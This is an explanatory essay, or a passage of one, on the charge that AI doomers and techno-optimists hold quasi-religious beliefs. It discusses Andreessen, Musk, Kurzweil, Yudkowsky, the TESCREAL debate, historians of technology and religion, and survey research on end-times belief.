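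Andreessen also counts the deaths that delaying AI would cause but not those it might prevent. Suppose that a year's delay would cause a million deaths and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point. The delay would then save 80 million lives on average. If it lowered the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 80,000 on average, far fewer than the million lost. The deaths caused and prevented would be equal at about an eightieth of a percentage point. Andreessen reaches his conclusion because he puts the risk at roughly zero, and somebody who disagreed about that could use his reasoning to call acceleration murder. Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes on data centres has the same structure, with a higher estimate of the danger.

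In the manifesto, Andreessen also calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", because "we are literally making sand think". Alchemists hoped that the stone would turn common metals into gold, and some expected it to prolong life. Andreessen later explained the comparison to the podcaster Joe Rogan, in an exchange that Futurism reported. He said that Isaac Newton spent 20 years looking for a way to turn something common into something rare, and that the AI industry makes chips from silicon, which comes from sand, and gets thought out of them. The comparison is slightly unfortunate, since Newton failed. It is also only decorative, because Andreessen's point that a cheap material now produces something valuable doesn't depend on alchemy.

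### Promises of salvation

Kurzweil expects people to use technology to escape the limits of their biological brains and bodies and to take control of their mortality. This closely resembles Christian hope. *AI Apocalypse?*, a 2025 Associated Press story by Krysta Fauria, quotes the religion scholar Robert Geraci on ancient apocalyptic writing, in which God promises a new world and believers need a "glorious new body" to live in it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a similar pattern across techno-utopian thought, which holds that the world is broken, the body dies, the mind is trapped in matter, and technology will fix all of this.

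Kurzweil has conceded much of the likeness. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* recounts an email to the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn in which he admitted an "essential equivalence" between the metaphors that transhumanists and Christians use for resurrection, consciousness and mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer). He added that all answers to existential questions are metaphors, and that atheists and theists only choose different ones. His concession is limited, because he was comparing ways of talking, which leaves open whether a computer could ever run a copy of somebody's mind. Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, went further and said that the resurrection and the singularity were the same event.

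Musk's promise is more exact. In the summer of 2026 he told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", and people online quickly mocked the forecast, according to Fortune (2026). The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* quotes his reasoning that people want money to buy goods and services, so if robots and AI provide more of these than anyone could consume, nobody will need money. Fortune also reported that in January he had told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter".

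Musk's prediction of abundance faces ordinary economic objections. The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, accepted that such abundance might come, but asked how income would reach people. An economy can produce plenty while people without jobs have no claim on any of it. Some things, such as a house on a particular beach, would also stay scarce, and people would still need a way to decide who gets them. Andreessen disagrees with Musk too, saying that human wants are infinite and that paid work can therefore grow forever. Two of the best-known techno-optimists thus expect different futures, which makes it harder to treat them as followers of one creed.

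The essayist Sam Kahn, writing in November 2026, calls Musk's forecast an eschatological vision, one about the end times, like the biblical promise that swords will become ploughshares. He thinks it is a mistake to read it as economics. He also thinks it is a sales pitch. Musk sells cars, space flights and AI, and Kahn compares him to a preacher telling his flock that "millennium is coming, so tithe your money now". The timing gives his suspicion some support. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, notes that Musk was talking this way just before SpaceX sold shares to the public and made him the world's first trillionaire.

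Kahn is less persuasive when he denies that Musk made an economic prediction. Musk gave a date and a mechanism, and anyone can check in 2036 whether money still matters. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, challenged him to act on his belief, and Musk hinted that he might donate his fortune, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk to Donate His Wealth Before 2036?* (2026). A donation would be good evidence that Musk is sincere, but not that his prediction is correct.

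In an August 2026 *Washington Post* column, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger argues more broadly that technology companies used to be concerned with means and have turned, with AI, to ultimate ends. He compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State through which religious revivals swept in the nineteenth century. His main example is Yudkowsky, who as a teenager, before he turned against AI, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". That phrase is secular but sounds religious, and it fits Shullenberger's thesis much better than Andreessen's description of AI as a "universal problem solver", which is a means.

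Shullenberger includes the founders of Anthropic among the people pursuing a "quasi-divine superintelligence". One of them, Dario Amodei, had already objected to this way of thinking in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He disliked how leaders of AI companies, and public figures who warn about AI risk, talked as if they would single-handedly bring about the future, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous for companies to imagine themselves shaping the world alone, and for anyone to see practical goals in religious terms. He objected to people claiming a personal mission to fulfil large promises, but not to the promises themselves. In the same essay he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and he took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which kindly machines watch over humanity.

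### Inevitability, sacrifice and commercial interest

Some critics object mainly to the claim that an AI paradise is inevitable. In *Conjuring the End*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) argues that people who convincingly claim to know humanity's inevitable future have always gained power by doing so. Once enough people repeat that AI will bring doom or salvation, she says, they treat it as a fact, then as something sacred, and stop considering any future that AI does not determine. She makes this charge against both doomers and optimists, whom she calls "two sides of the same quasi-spiritual coin".

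Only some of what Andreessen says about the future supports Schwarz. He writes that the "techno-capital machine", the philosopher Nick Land's name for technology and markets working together, never ends and spirals continuously upward. But he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people have a duty to fight for a better one. Andreessen wants a deliberate push to ensure the fulfilment of Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that each technological advance speeds up later ones. If people have to ensure this, it is not inevitable. His claim that slowing AI can amount to murder also assumes that AI can be slowed. The contradiction does not refute Schwarz, since Calvinists believed in predestination and worked hard anyway.

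Other optimists make the same complaint. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, calls himself a techno-optimist and notes that he has founded two AI companies. For him, optimism means working on the risks, not declaring a good outcome inevitable and treating people who see dangers as enemies. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, describes himself in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* as an active rather than a passive optimist. The charge that optimists treat a good outcome as inevitable does not apply to either writer.

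TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) uses "eschatology" for any set of beliefs about where things are heading and what that requires in the present. By this definition, both the New York politician Zohran Mamdani and Stephen Miller, an architect of the Trump administration's immigration policy, have eschatologies. Because the term covers both men, and presumably everyone else with political hopes, applying it to techno-optimists doesn't show that they are unusually religious. The definition is still useful because it draws attention to how people derive present duties from forecasts. Andreessen, for example, expects AI to cure diseases, so he thinks people are obliged to build it quickly and give up precautions they might otherwise want.

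In The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises* (September 2026), Colton Bernasol describes what people have to give up as a sacrifice. He says it includes the environment and that workers are "being offered up" too. He recalls a seminary lecture where an audience member promised that AI would let everybody be a manager, and he heard in this a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism. The sociologist Max Weber argued a century earlier that capitalism grew out of a Puritan attitude to work.

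Giving something up for a later benefit is not religious in itself, since people who build railways do it too. The comparison to religion is stronger when someone other than the person making the sacrifice benefits, and when the benefit is too distant to check. Andreessen denies that workers or the environment are being harmed. He predicts that technology will raise wages and reduce pollution, so he and Bernasol disagree about facts that economists can measure. Musk's advice not to save for retirement is a clearer case of sacrifice, because people who follow it will be poor in old age if he is wrong, while those who save anyway will have missed a few holidays if he is right.

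Schwarz thinks all this is ultimately about money. Investors profit when the public believes a startup can deliver something almost divine, because the belief raises the company's value. She cites Peter Thiel's business book *Zero to One*, in which he calls a great company "a conspiracy to change the world". 404 Media similarly notes that Andreessen wants markets to decide how people use technology and, as a venture capitalist, has unusual influence in those markets. He published his manifesto on his firm's website. Unlike a creed, it comes with a standard legal notice, in which the firm attributes such posts to their individual authors and warns that forecasts may change without notice.

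A financial interest is a good reason to check somebody's claims, but it does not make them false. Like Andreessen with his Baptists and bootleggers, Schwarz has to say who believes the talk of salvation and who is only selling it. She could reply that the sellers need only a few customers who sincerely believe it.

### The optimists' defence

The best argument for techno-optimism is that technology has already made most people much better off. Andreessen opens with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy, who points out that a person from ancient Sumer would have found life in England in 1066 quite familiar, and that living standards in many countries began to rise rapidly only in the eighteenth century. Andreessen credits technology with better harvests, electric light and vaccines. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they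 create, and the rest goes to society. A historian could accept all of these claims without relying on faith.

The record of past inventions supports a weaker conclusion than the one Andreessen draws. Smith thinks that technology usually makes life better for most people, but not always. The gains can also take a long time to reach those who lose their work. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that they were protesting against factory owners who used machines to push down wages, not against technology itself. The record is also less reassuring about superintelligence than about other inventions, because nobody has built anything more capable than humans before.

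Optimists can also say that their claims are testable, and some are. Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically, and he defines abundance as falling prices, which statisticians track every month. His predictions about wages, jobs and energy can also be proved wrong. But the manifesto includes other beliefs that cannot be tested. For example, he says more technology can solve any material problem, so if a problem persists, a believer can always call for more technology. In his June essay, Andreessen had asked doomers what observation would prove them wrong, but no observation could prove this belief wrong.

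In a section of his essay headed "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", Andreessen writes "We are not Utopians" and sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, which takes people as they are and expects improvement by small steps. Elsewhere he describes much larger changes. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" and multiply everyone's energy use by a thousand, and he expects 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. But unlike the perfected age that millenarians expect, his future has no final state, since growth continues.

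Andreessen would presumably reject the religious label too. He says that material abundance leaves room for religion, and that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". More recently, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

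An optimist can fairly add that a manifesto's style is separate from its argument. Without its 113 uses of "We believe", Andreessen's manifesto would still contain a case for growth, markets and AI that readers could examine. The style does weaken that case in one place. Andreessen lists patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that whoever reads them will become a techno-optimist, so readers who want to check a particular claim have only a list of names. Otherwise the defence is sound, but doomers are entitled to it too, and Andreessen cannot consistently rely on it while dismissing their view as millenarian because of how it sounds.

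The counter-charge applies more strongly to *effective accelerationism* (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and favours building AI as fast as possible, partly for reasons taken from physics. Andreessen used its acronym in his Twitter name, linked to two of its anonymous leaders, and counts them both among his saints.

### The pope and the Christian investors

Some people in this dispute are religious in the literal sense. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), whose Latin title means "magnificent humanity", gives its theme as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on May 15th, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the treatment of industrial workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI partly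 as a question about labour. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he presented the letter himself, which most popes left to cardinals, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah was in the audience.

Pope Leo had already tried to engage the industry in November 2025, when he wrote on X that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation" and asked people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Andreessen replied with a meme of a magazine interviewer raising her eyebrows as she asked the actress Sydney Sweeney about a controversial jeans advertisement. The San Francisco Standard's *Marc Andreessen v. the pope* reported that he soon deleted it and never explained what he meant. Isaiah Taylor, who runs a nuclear reactor startup, commented "Hubris". The publisher Mike Solana doubted that many of the pope's new defenders had been to Mass that morning, and the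 investor Shaun Maguire defended Andreessen as a deep thinker.

By treating engineers as partners in God's creation, the pope had given technology a more exalted role than Andreessen ever has, even in his manifesto. If Andreessen objected to anything in particular, it was probably the request for moral discernment, which sounds like the "tech ethics" on his list of enemies. Leo uses religious language to ask the people selling AI for restraint, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such language always serves them. Earlier that year, he had accused AI investors of "totally ignoring the value of human beings".

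Other Christians use it to defend the industry. Mother Jones (2026) reports that several investors, including Thiel, Katherine Boyle of Andreessen's firm and Trae Stephens of the defence company Anduril, are trying to persuade believers that progress is a moral good and that they have a duty to embrace technology. The magazine calls this "the prosperity gospel of technology", after the preachers who promise that faith will make their followers rich. Will Manidis, an entrepreneur who supports such an effort, told the magazine that the industry lacks a "coherent apologetic", a reasoned defence like the ones theologians make for Christianity. He wants one because the public is turning against AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2025, more than half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021.

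These investors are openly religious, so critics don't need to prove that their views are quasi-religious and have questioned their motives instead. Epstein, the humanist chaplain, told Mother Jones that they are "trying to imbue wealth with meaning". The American Spectator's *Christianity, Inc*, a conservative critique, asks who benefits when technology leaders start talking about faith. Both have reason to be suspicious, but a Christian who thinks that God wants people to cure diseases may be sincere, and whether AI will cure diseases does not depend on that sincerity.

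Religious believers disagree at least as much as secular people do. In *Against the Machine* (2025), the Orthodox Christian writer Paul Kingsnorth treats technology as a half-conscious force hostile to Christianity. At a conservative conference in the summer of 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told Shyam Sankar that the AI industry consists of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who see humanity as a starter program for superintelligence. Sankar called the doomers a cult a year later.

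Some employees of technology companies have gone back to church. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that they are looking for community, professional contacts and answers to questions AI has raised. Geraci thinks some go to learn how to tell the human from the machine. If he is right, those employees are not treating AI as a religion, and may want an older religion partly as protection against AI.

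## What historians and scholars of religion have found

Historians and scholars of religion were studying people's hopes for machines long before doomers and techno-optimists began calling each other cultists. Most of their work concerns salvation by technology: escaping death, perfecting the mind and remaking the world. They have written much less about people who expect AI to kill everyone. According to the best-known thesis about this group, they are optimists who lost confidence.

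### Technology and salvation since the Middle Ages

The historian David Noble gave the longest account in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). According to Noble, early Christians saw no connection between tools and salvation. Gorcenski's *Making God* quotes Noble's summary of St Augustine's outlook, in which technology "had nothing whatsoever to do with transcendence". Around 1,200 years ago, European monks began to hope that their labour would help return humanity to God, and to see the mastery of nature as part of God's will. Noble also discusses Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and expected the last to be spiritual. Christopher Columbus held similar views and hoped to help free Jerusalem.

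In *Networks, Cryptography, and the Next World to Come*, Pucheu (2024) shows that American preachers and politicians greeted one network after another as a step towards the Christian millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ on earth. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards thought that ships and roads would join the world into a single church. Edward Everett, a Unitarian orator, argued that building a railway was as natural as paddling a canoe, because God gave people the power to do both. After engineers laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858, the minister Henry Bellows looked forward to "a common, a right, and happy understanding among all nations".

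Bellows's religious enthusiasm accompanied both a correct prediction, that the telegraph would transform communication, and a wrong one, that it would bring peace. Hopes for networks were not always Christian. In France, the followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon promoted networks as part of an anticlerical movement, though Saint-Simon himself wanted networks to support a new religion centred on humanity.

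Noble's evidence is stronger for space travel than for AI. He wrote that religious preoccupations "constitute a major motivation" behind space travel, and a historian can check that against the letters and speeches of devout engineers. For AI, he pointed to advocates who "wax eloquent" about immortality and resurrection by machine. Most of those advocates are not Christians, though they share a Christian hope, so it is less clear that religion motivated them. Some of their vocabulary does have a religious past. In 1989 the writer Rudy Rucker said that the "manifest destiny of mankind" was to pass life and intelligence on to computers. Nineteenth-century Americans had used "manifest destiny" for their belief that God meant them to fill the continent.

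Pucheu warns that Americans use religious language so freely that observers struggle to tell faith from salesmanship. One Bitcoin "church", called 0xΩ, was a kind of trolling. He prefers the term "religiosity", which is looser than "religion" and describes something that can grow out of older faiths or arise on its own.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most detailed comparison between AI and one religious tradition. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he compared popular science books about robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism and found three shared features: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same name draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

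His main authors are the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised Moravec's ideas. Both complain that biological minds learn slowly and die too soon. They argue that computers will improve exponentially until they far surpass people, and that people will keep up by copying their minds into machines. Moravec expected a comfortable period on earth first, and then a "Mind Fire" of intelligence spreading across the universe. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, read these two stages as influenced by Christ's thousand-year reign and the New Jerusalem that follows it.

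In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) draws his comparison from ancient texts that include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. He adds that Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them accurately. The table compares the features he discusses with MIRI's case for catastrophe, which he did not include in his own comparison.

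| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | MIRI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind is valuable, the body holds it back | Absent |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People forget, age and die | Absent: the danger is a machine nobody has built yet |
| New world | God's purified kingdom | Cyberspace, then a thinking universe | Absent: extinction ends the story |
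| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Minds running on machines | Absent |
| Certainty | God has planned it | Evolution makes it inevitable | Conditional on somebody building superintelligence |
| Timing | Soon | Within decades | Often soon, with no agreed date |

Moravec's and Kurzweil's books closely match the ancient apocalypse in their whole plot, not just in stray words. A few of the other writers Geraci discusses depart from it. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Doomers' predictions match far less well, because the ancient apocalypse was good news for its readers, whereas doomers warn of extinction. Yudkowsky's hope of settling other galaxies resembles the new world that the apocalypse promised, but a person could accept every step of MIRI's argument without sharing that hope.

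Geraci also claims that the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds comes from pervasive Jewish and Christian ideas. His best evidence is Japan, where people had the same technology but told different stories about it. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured things as well as in trees and rocks, and priests often performed rituals when the first industrial robots arrived in factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though Geraci notes that this does not set them apart, since in Mori's Buddhism everything has it. Japanese traditions helped make robots welcome, but did not promise people an escape from the body.

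A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of religion, because Japan and the United States also differ in their industries, politics and popular fiction. Geraci himself offers a second explanation, that authors who reject God use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. A writer may borrow a religious theme to persuade readers without having got the underlying belief from religion.

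In a critique that Geraci and Robinson published in the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci left out race and colonialism. Ali argues that medieval Christians' image of a threatening Muslim enemy shaped Western ideas about the end of the world, and that current talk of existential risk may serve to preserve white dominance. Historians can trace the medieval influence, but the claim about existential risk needs evidence of what such talk achieves and who benefits from it.

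### Anxiety and social role

The anthropologist Beth Singler observed communities interested in AI, in person and online. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that anxiety underlies both hope and fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. Her example of hope is a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where up to 60 people, mostly young men, discussed how technology might end suffering and death. One speaker proposed altering people to be happier from birth. Singler told members that their search for one rule underlying all ethics sounded like talk about a deity, and they strongly denied it.

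Her example of despair is LessWrong's reaction to Roko's Basilisk, an imagined AI that punishes people who did not help create it. Some members themselves compared the idea to what they had heard in Sunday school and to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without religion. Many members could therefore have picked up religious patterns of thought in childhood. This shows only that influence was possible, since plenty of atheists who never think about AI also had religious parents.

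Fieldwork of this kind is a good way to learn what people say among themselves, including what they deny. Singler's evidence about doomers is thinner than her evidence about transhumanists, because the Basilisk is an odd example of what doomers believe. It judges people, while the machine in MIRI's argument is indifferent to them. Anxiety is also a very general cause, since anyone who wants the world to be different, trade unionists as much as transhumanists, is worried about how it is now.

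In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Epstein, a chaplain for atheists, treats technology as playing the social role of a religion. He is interested in what it does for the people who devote themselves to it. He observes that people in the industry present their leaders as prophets and oracles, long for immortality, and hold theological conversations without recognising them as such, because religion is "a dirty word in tech". Drawing on Ernest Becker's idea of the "denial of death", he thinks that comfortable people who have lost religion may turn to an even bigger story to avoid facing their own mortality.

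Epstein's account explains the appeal of uploading better than the appeal of doom. He says that people imagine vast forces that are interested in their thoughts, but a superintelligence that kills humans for their resources has no such interest. His account may still be right about the industry as a community, because technology could give engineers purpose, leaders and a shared story even if everything they predicted about AI came true.

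### TESCREAL and its critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that doomers and optimists belong to one tradition. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, singularitarians expect runaway technological progress to transform the world, and cosmists want people to merge with machines and explore possibilities far beyond present science. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces their 2024 paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

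In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that a group of twentieth-century atheists felt the loss of the meaning and hope that religion provides, and invented "a new, secular religion" with a heaven that people build for themselves. Cryonics companies, which freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, offer its version of resurrection, and AGI takes the place of God. According to Torres, optimists expect AGI to deliver heaven, while doomers want the same heaven but fear the god will turn out to be a demon.

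Torres has some good evidence that both camps hope humans will travel to other stars. When somebody asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Andreessen also looks forward to interstellar travel, and once described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

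Torres also gives historical reasons for treating the seven movements as a bundle. Each grew out of earlier ones, and the same people were active in several. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, were both early Extropians. Torres and Gebru trace the bundle back to eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Historians can check these claims about descent in membership lists and letters.

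The category is much looser than the history behind it. Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", but also says that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations of transhumanism, so anyone who holds one of those three is already linked to two. Someone who gives money for malaria nets and worries about pandemics a century from now would also count, through effective altruism and longtermism, even if they had never wanted to upload their mind to a computer. The organisation Globaia cautions in its summary of the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views the paper describes.

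Ozy Brennan raises this objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that an outsider might miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would notice similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech, but would be wrong to conclude that the two parties share one creed. Brennan says that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, and that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

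Brennan also responds to the religious charge by arguing that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." This is a fair reply to the complaint about meaning and hope, but a weaker reply to the parallels with resurrection and heaven, which are more specific than wanting a better world.

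Brennan's strongest point is that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Whether people give AI priority over climate change depends on whether they think it could cause extinction within 30 years. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate. Someone can therefore reject the TESCREAL vision of heaven entirely and still agree with the doomers' main demand. Torres's own forecast would also count as apocalyptic under a loose enough definition.

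In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres says that calling TESCREAL a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they consider dangerous. A hostile label can still pick out a real group, but its users have a reason to stretch the group's boundaries.

Adam Becker covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The political scientist Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book favourably, explains in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, who expects perfect health and immortality if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Becker thinks these ideas rest on confidence that technology can solve every problem, and that accepting physical limits would force people to face difficult political choices. Farrell adds that the book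 is about AI as a myth and explains little about how machine learning works. It is therefore useful on where the hopes came from, but offers little evidence about what a particular system might do.

In an *Atlantic* article quoted by Religion News Service, Becker also says that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve everything. Warnings may well make a company's product sound powerful. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban that product, and if they succeed, the companies will lose far more than they gained from the publicity.

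### Likeness and descent

Scholars and critics have proposed different origins for the same ideas. Geraci traces them to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the apocalypse. Farrell traces them to alchemy, and compares today's politicians with the Emperor Rudolf II, who wasted his realm's money on a search for the Philosopher's Stone. In VoegelinView's *Technological Religions*, the sociologist Paul O'Connor traces them to Gnosticism, a group of ancient beliefs in which special knowledge frees people from a flawed material world. He follows the philosopher Eric Voegelin, who made a similar argument about Nazism and communism.

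Each critic tends to find in Kurzweil the tradition he began with. The wish to live forever fits all three traditions, so its presence in Kurzweil doesn't show which one he inherited it from, or whether he inherited it at all. Hughes (2012), himself a transhumanist, writes that people have imagined radical improvements to their lives for as long as they have been capable of abstract thought. If he is right, the similarity may come from a common fear of death rather than from borrowing.

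It is also easy to find matches when the features are chosen after the fact. O'Connor's examples of a promised heaven on earth include new drugs and a personal tutor for every child, which are modest compared with what Revelation promises. Geraci's features are harder to match, but he chose them to describe a resemblance he had already noticed. Ancient apocalypses also include a God who judges the wicked, which Moravec's future lacks. A fairer test would choose the features in advance, count those that are missing as well as those that match, and look for the same features in movements that nobody thinks of as religious.

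Historical comparison can also expose weak explanations. O'Connor thinks AI attracts religious hopes because it extends the mind, whereas earlier machines extended the body. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody sought spiritual communion with the steam engine. But the Americans Pucheu describes came close, because they believed God had given them steam and electricity to begin the world again.

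To show that one idea descends from another, a historian has to find out who read whom. In Moravec's case, the known influence is science fiction. Geraci says in *Engineering Prophecies* that Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction authors influenced Moravec, and that Moravec first published his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. Christian ideas may have reached him through those authors, but showing that would take separate evidence.

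The Stoics show why the extra step matters. They thought the solar system was unstable and expected worlds to end repeatedly, but they did not get this idea from Christianity. Schliesser takes the example from the Roman philosopher Seneca's discussion of comets in the seventh book of the *Natural Questions*. Seneca wrote in the first century, when Christianity was only a few decades old and Stoicism had existed for more than 300 years.

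Schliesser also thinks that familiarity with Seneca is almost certainly why the stability of the solar system became one of the first great open questions after Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in 1687. If so, some modern scientific fears of catastrophe have Stoic origins. The Stoics' view was still religious, since they regarded the cosmos as divine, and they expected a repeating cycle rather than one final break. But the example does refute the claim that a scientific expectation of the end must come from Christianity, which is all Schliesser uses it to do.

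He also suggests that apocalyptic fear can arise without being inherited from an earlier tradition. Once scientists could build weapons of mass destruction at limited cost, he argues, such fear was to be expected given only "minimal assumptions about human nature". People who dreaded nuclear war in the 1960s may have borrowed their imagery from Revelation, but the missiles they feared were real. Research into the history of the imagery cannot show whether AI is a real danger in the way those missiles were.

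Historians can establish where a phrase came from, how an idea travelled and what a belief does for a community. Geraci tried to go further in 2018, arguing that the similarities between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question" the forecasts, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He immediately conceded that charting progress in hardware and software is at least more promising than trusting a vision seen at night. But he doubted that the trend would lead to godlike machines, and noted that Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on suggested replies to emails. AI has since advanced far beyond that, while nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted both more capable AI and mind uploading in the same books, and readers could not have told from the books' likeness to Revelation which forecast would do better.

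## What surveys, experiments and incidents show about believers

Surveys can test religious explanations of people's views on AI. If fear of AI is a new form of the Christian expectation that the world will end, people who already have that expectation should fear AI more than others. If, as Shyam Sankar said, AI fills the gap left by lost faith, it should appeal most to people without a religion. But national surveys reach very few rationalists or accelerationists, so critics of those communities usually point to incidents, including a firebombing, several deaths, an office chant and a few AI churches.

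### Belief that the end is near

Many Americans think the end is near for reasons unconnected with AI. When Pew Research Center asked 10,156 US adults in April 2022 whether "we are living in the end times", 39% said yes and 58% said no. The share who said yes was 76% in historically Black Protestant churches, 63% among evangelical Protestants, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religious affiliation. But "end times" is a vague phrase. Only 10% of adults thought Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime, so most of those who said yes did not expect to live to see his return.

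People also tell pollsters such things without acting on them. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford University ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. About 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The essay contrasts them with climate scientists, who behave as if they believe their warnings. By that standard, researchers who give up jobs at AI companies to warn about extinction probably believe what they say.

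For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people without a religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end within their lifetime. Participants answered questions about how soon they expected the end, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force would, how much control they felt they had, and whether the end would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, rated how severe it was, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law.

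Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that evangelicals and Muslims were the groups most likely to expect a divine force to end the world, and that they tended to see the end as a step towards something better. Nonreligious participants expected neither a divine cause nor a good outcome, and they thought the end was further away. Across the whole sample, people who expected a divine cause were less supportive of extreme preventive measures. Those who expected humans to cause the end saw global risks as more severe and, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, supported more extreme action.

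Doomers are much closer to the people who blame humans, because they think that people would cause the catastrophe, that it would be terrible and that governments can still prevent it. A person can therefore expect an imminent end without thinking about it as a believer in prophecy does. People who thought the end was close were also more willing to support extreme measures. Andreessen, who complained about the doomers' extreme demands, could cite that result, but anyone who had correctly noticed a real and urgent danger would also be more willing to support such measures.

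These results provide little evidence about AI in particular. Unregulated AI was one example within one of the five types of risk, so only about 280 people would have read about that type. The survey also cannot show whether people's beliefs about the end of the world caused their attitudes to the risks or the reverse.

### Belief in superhuman AI

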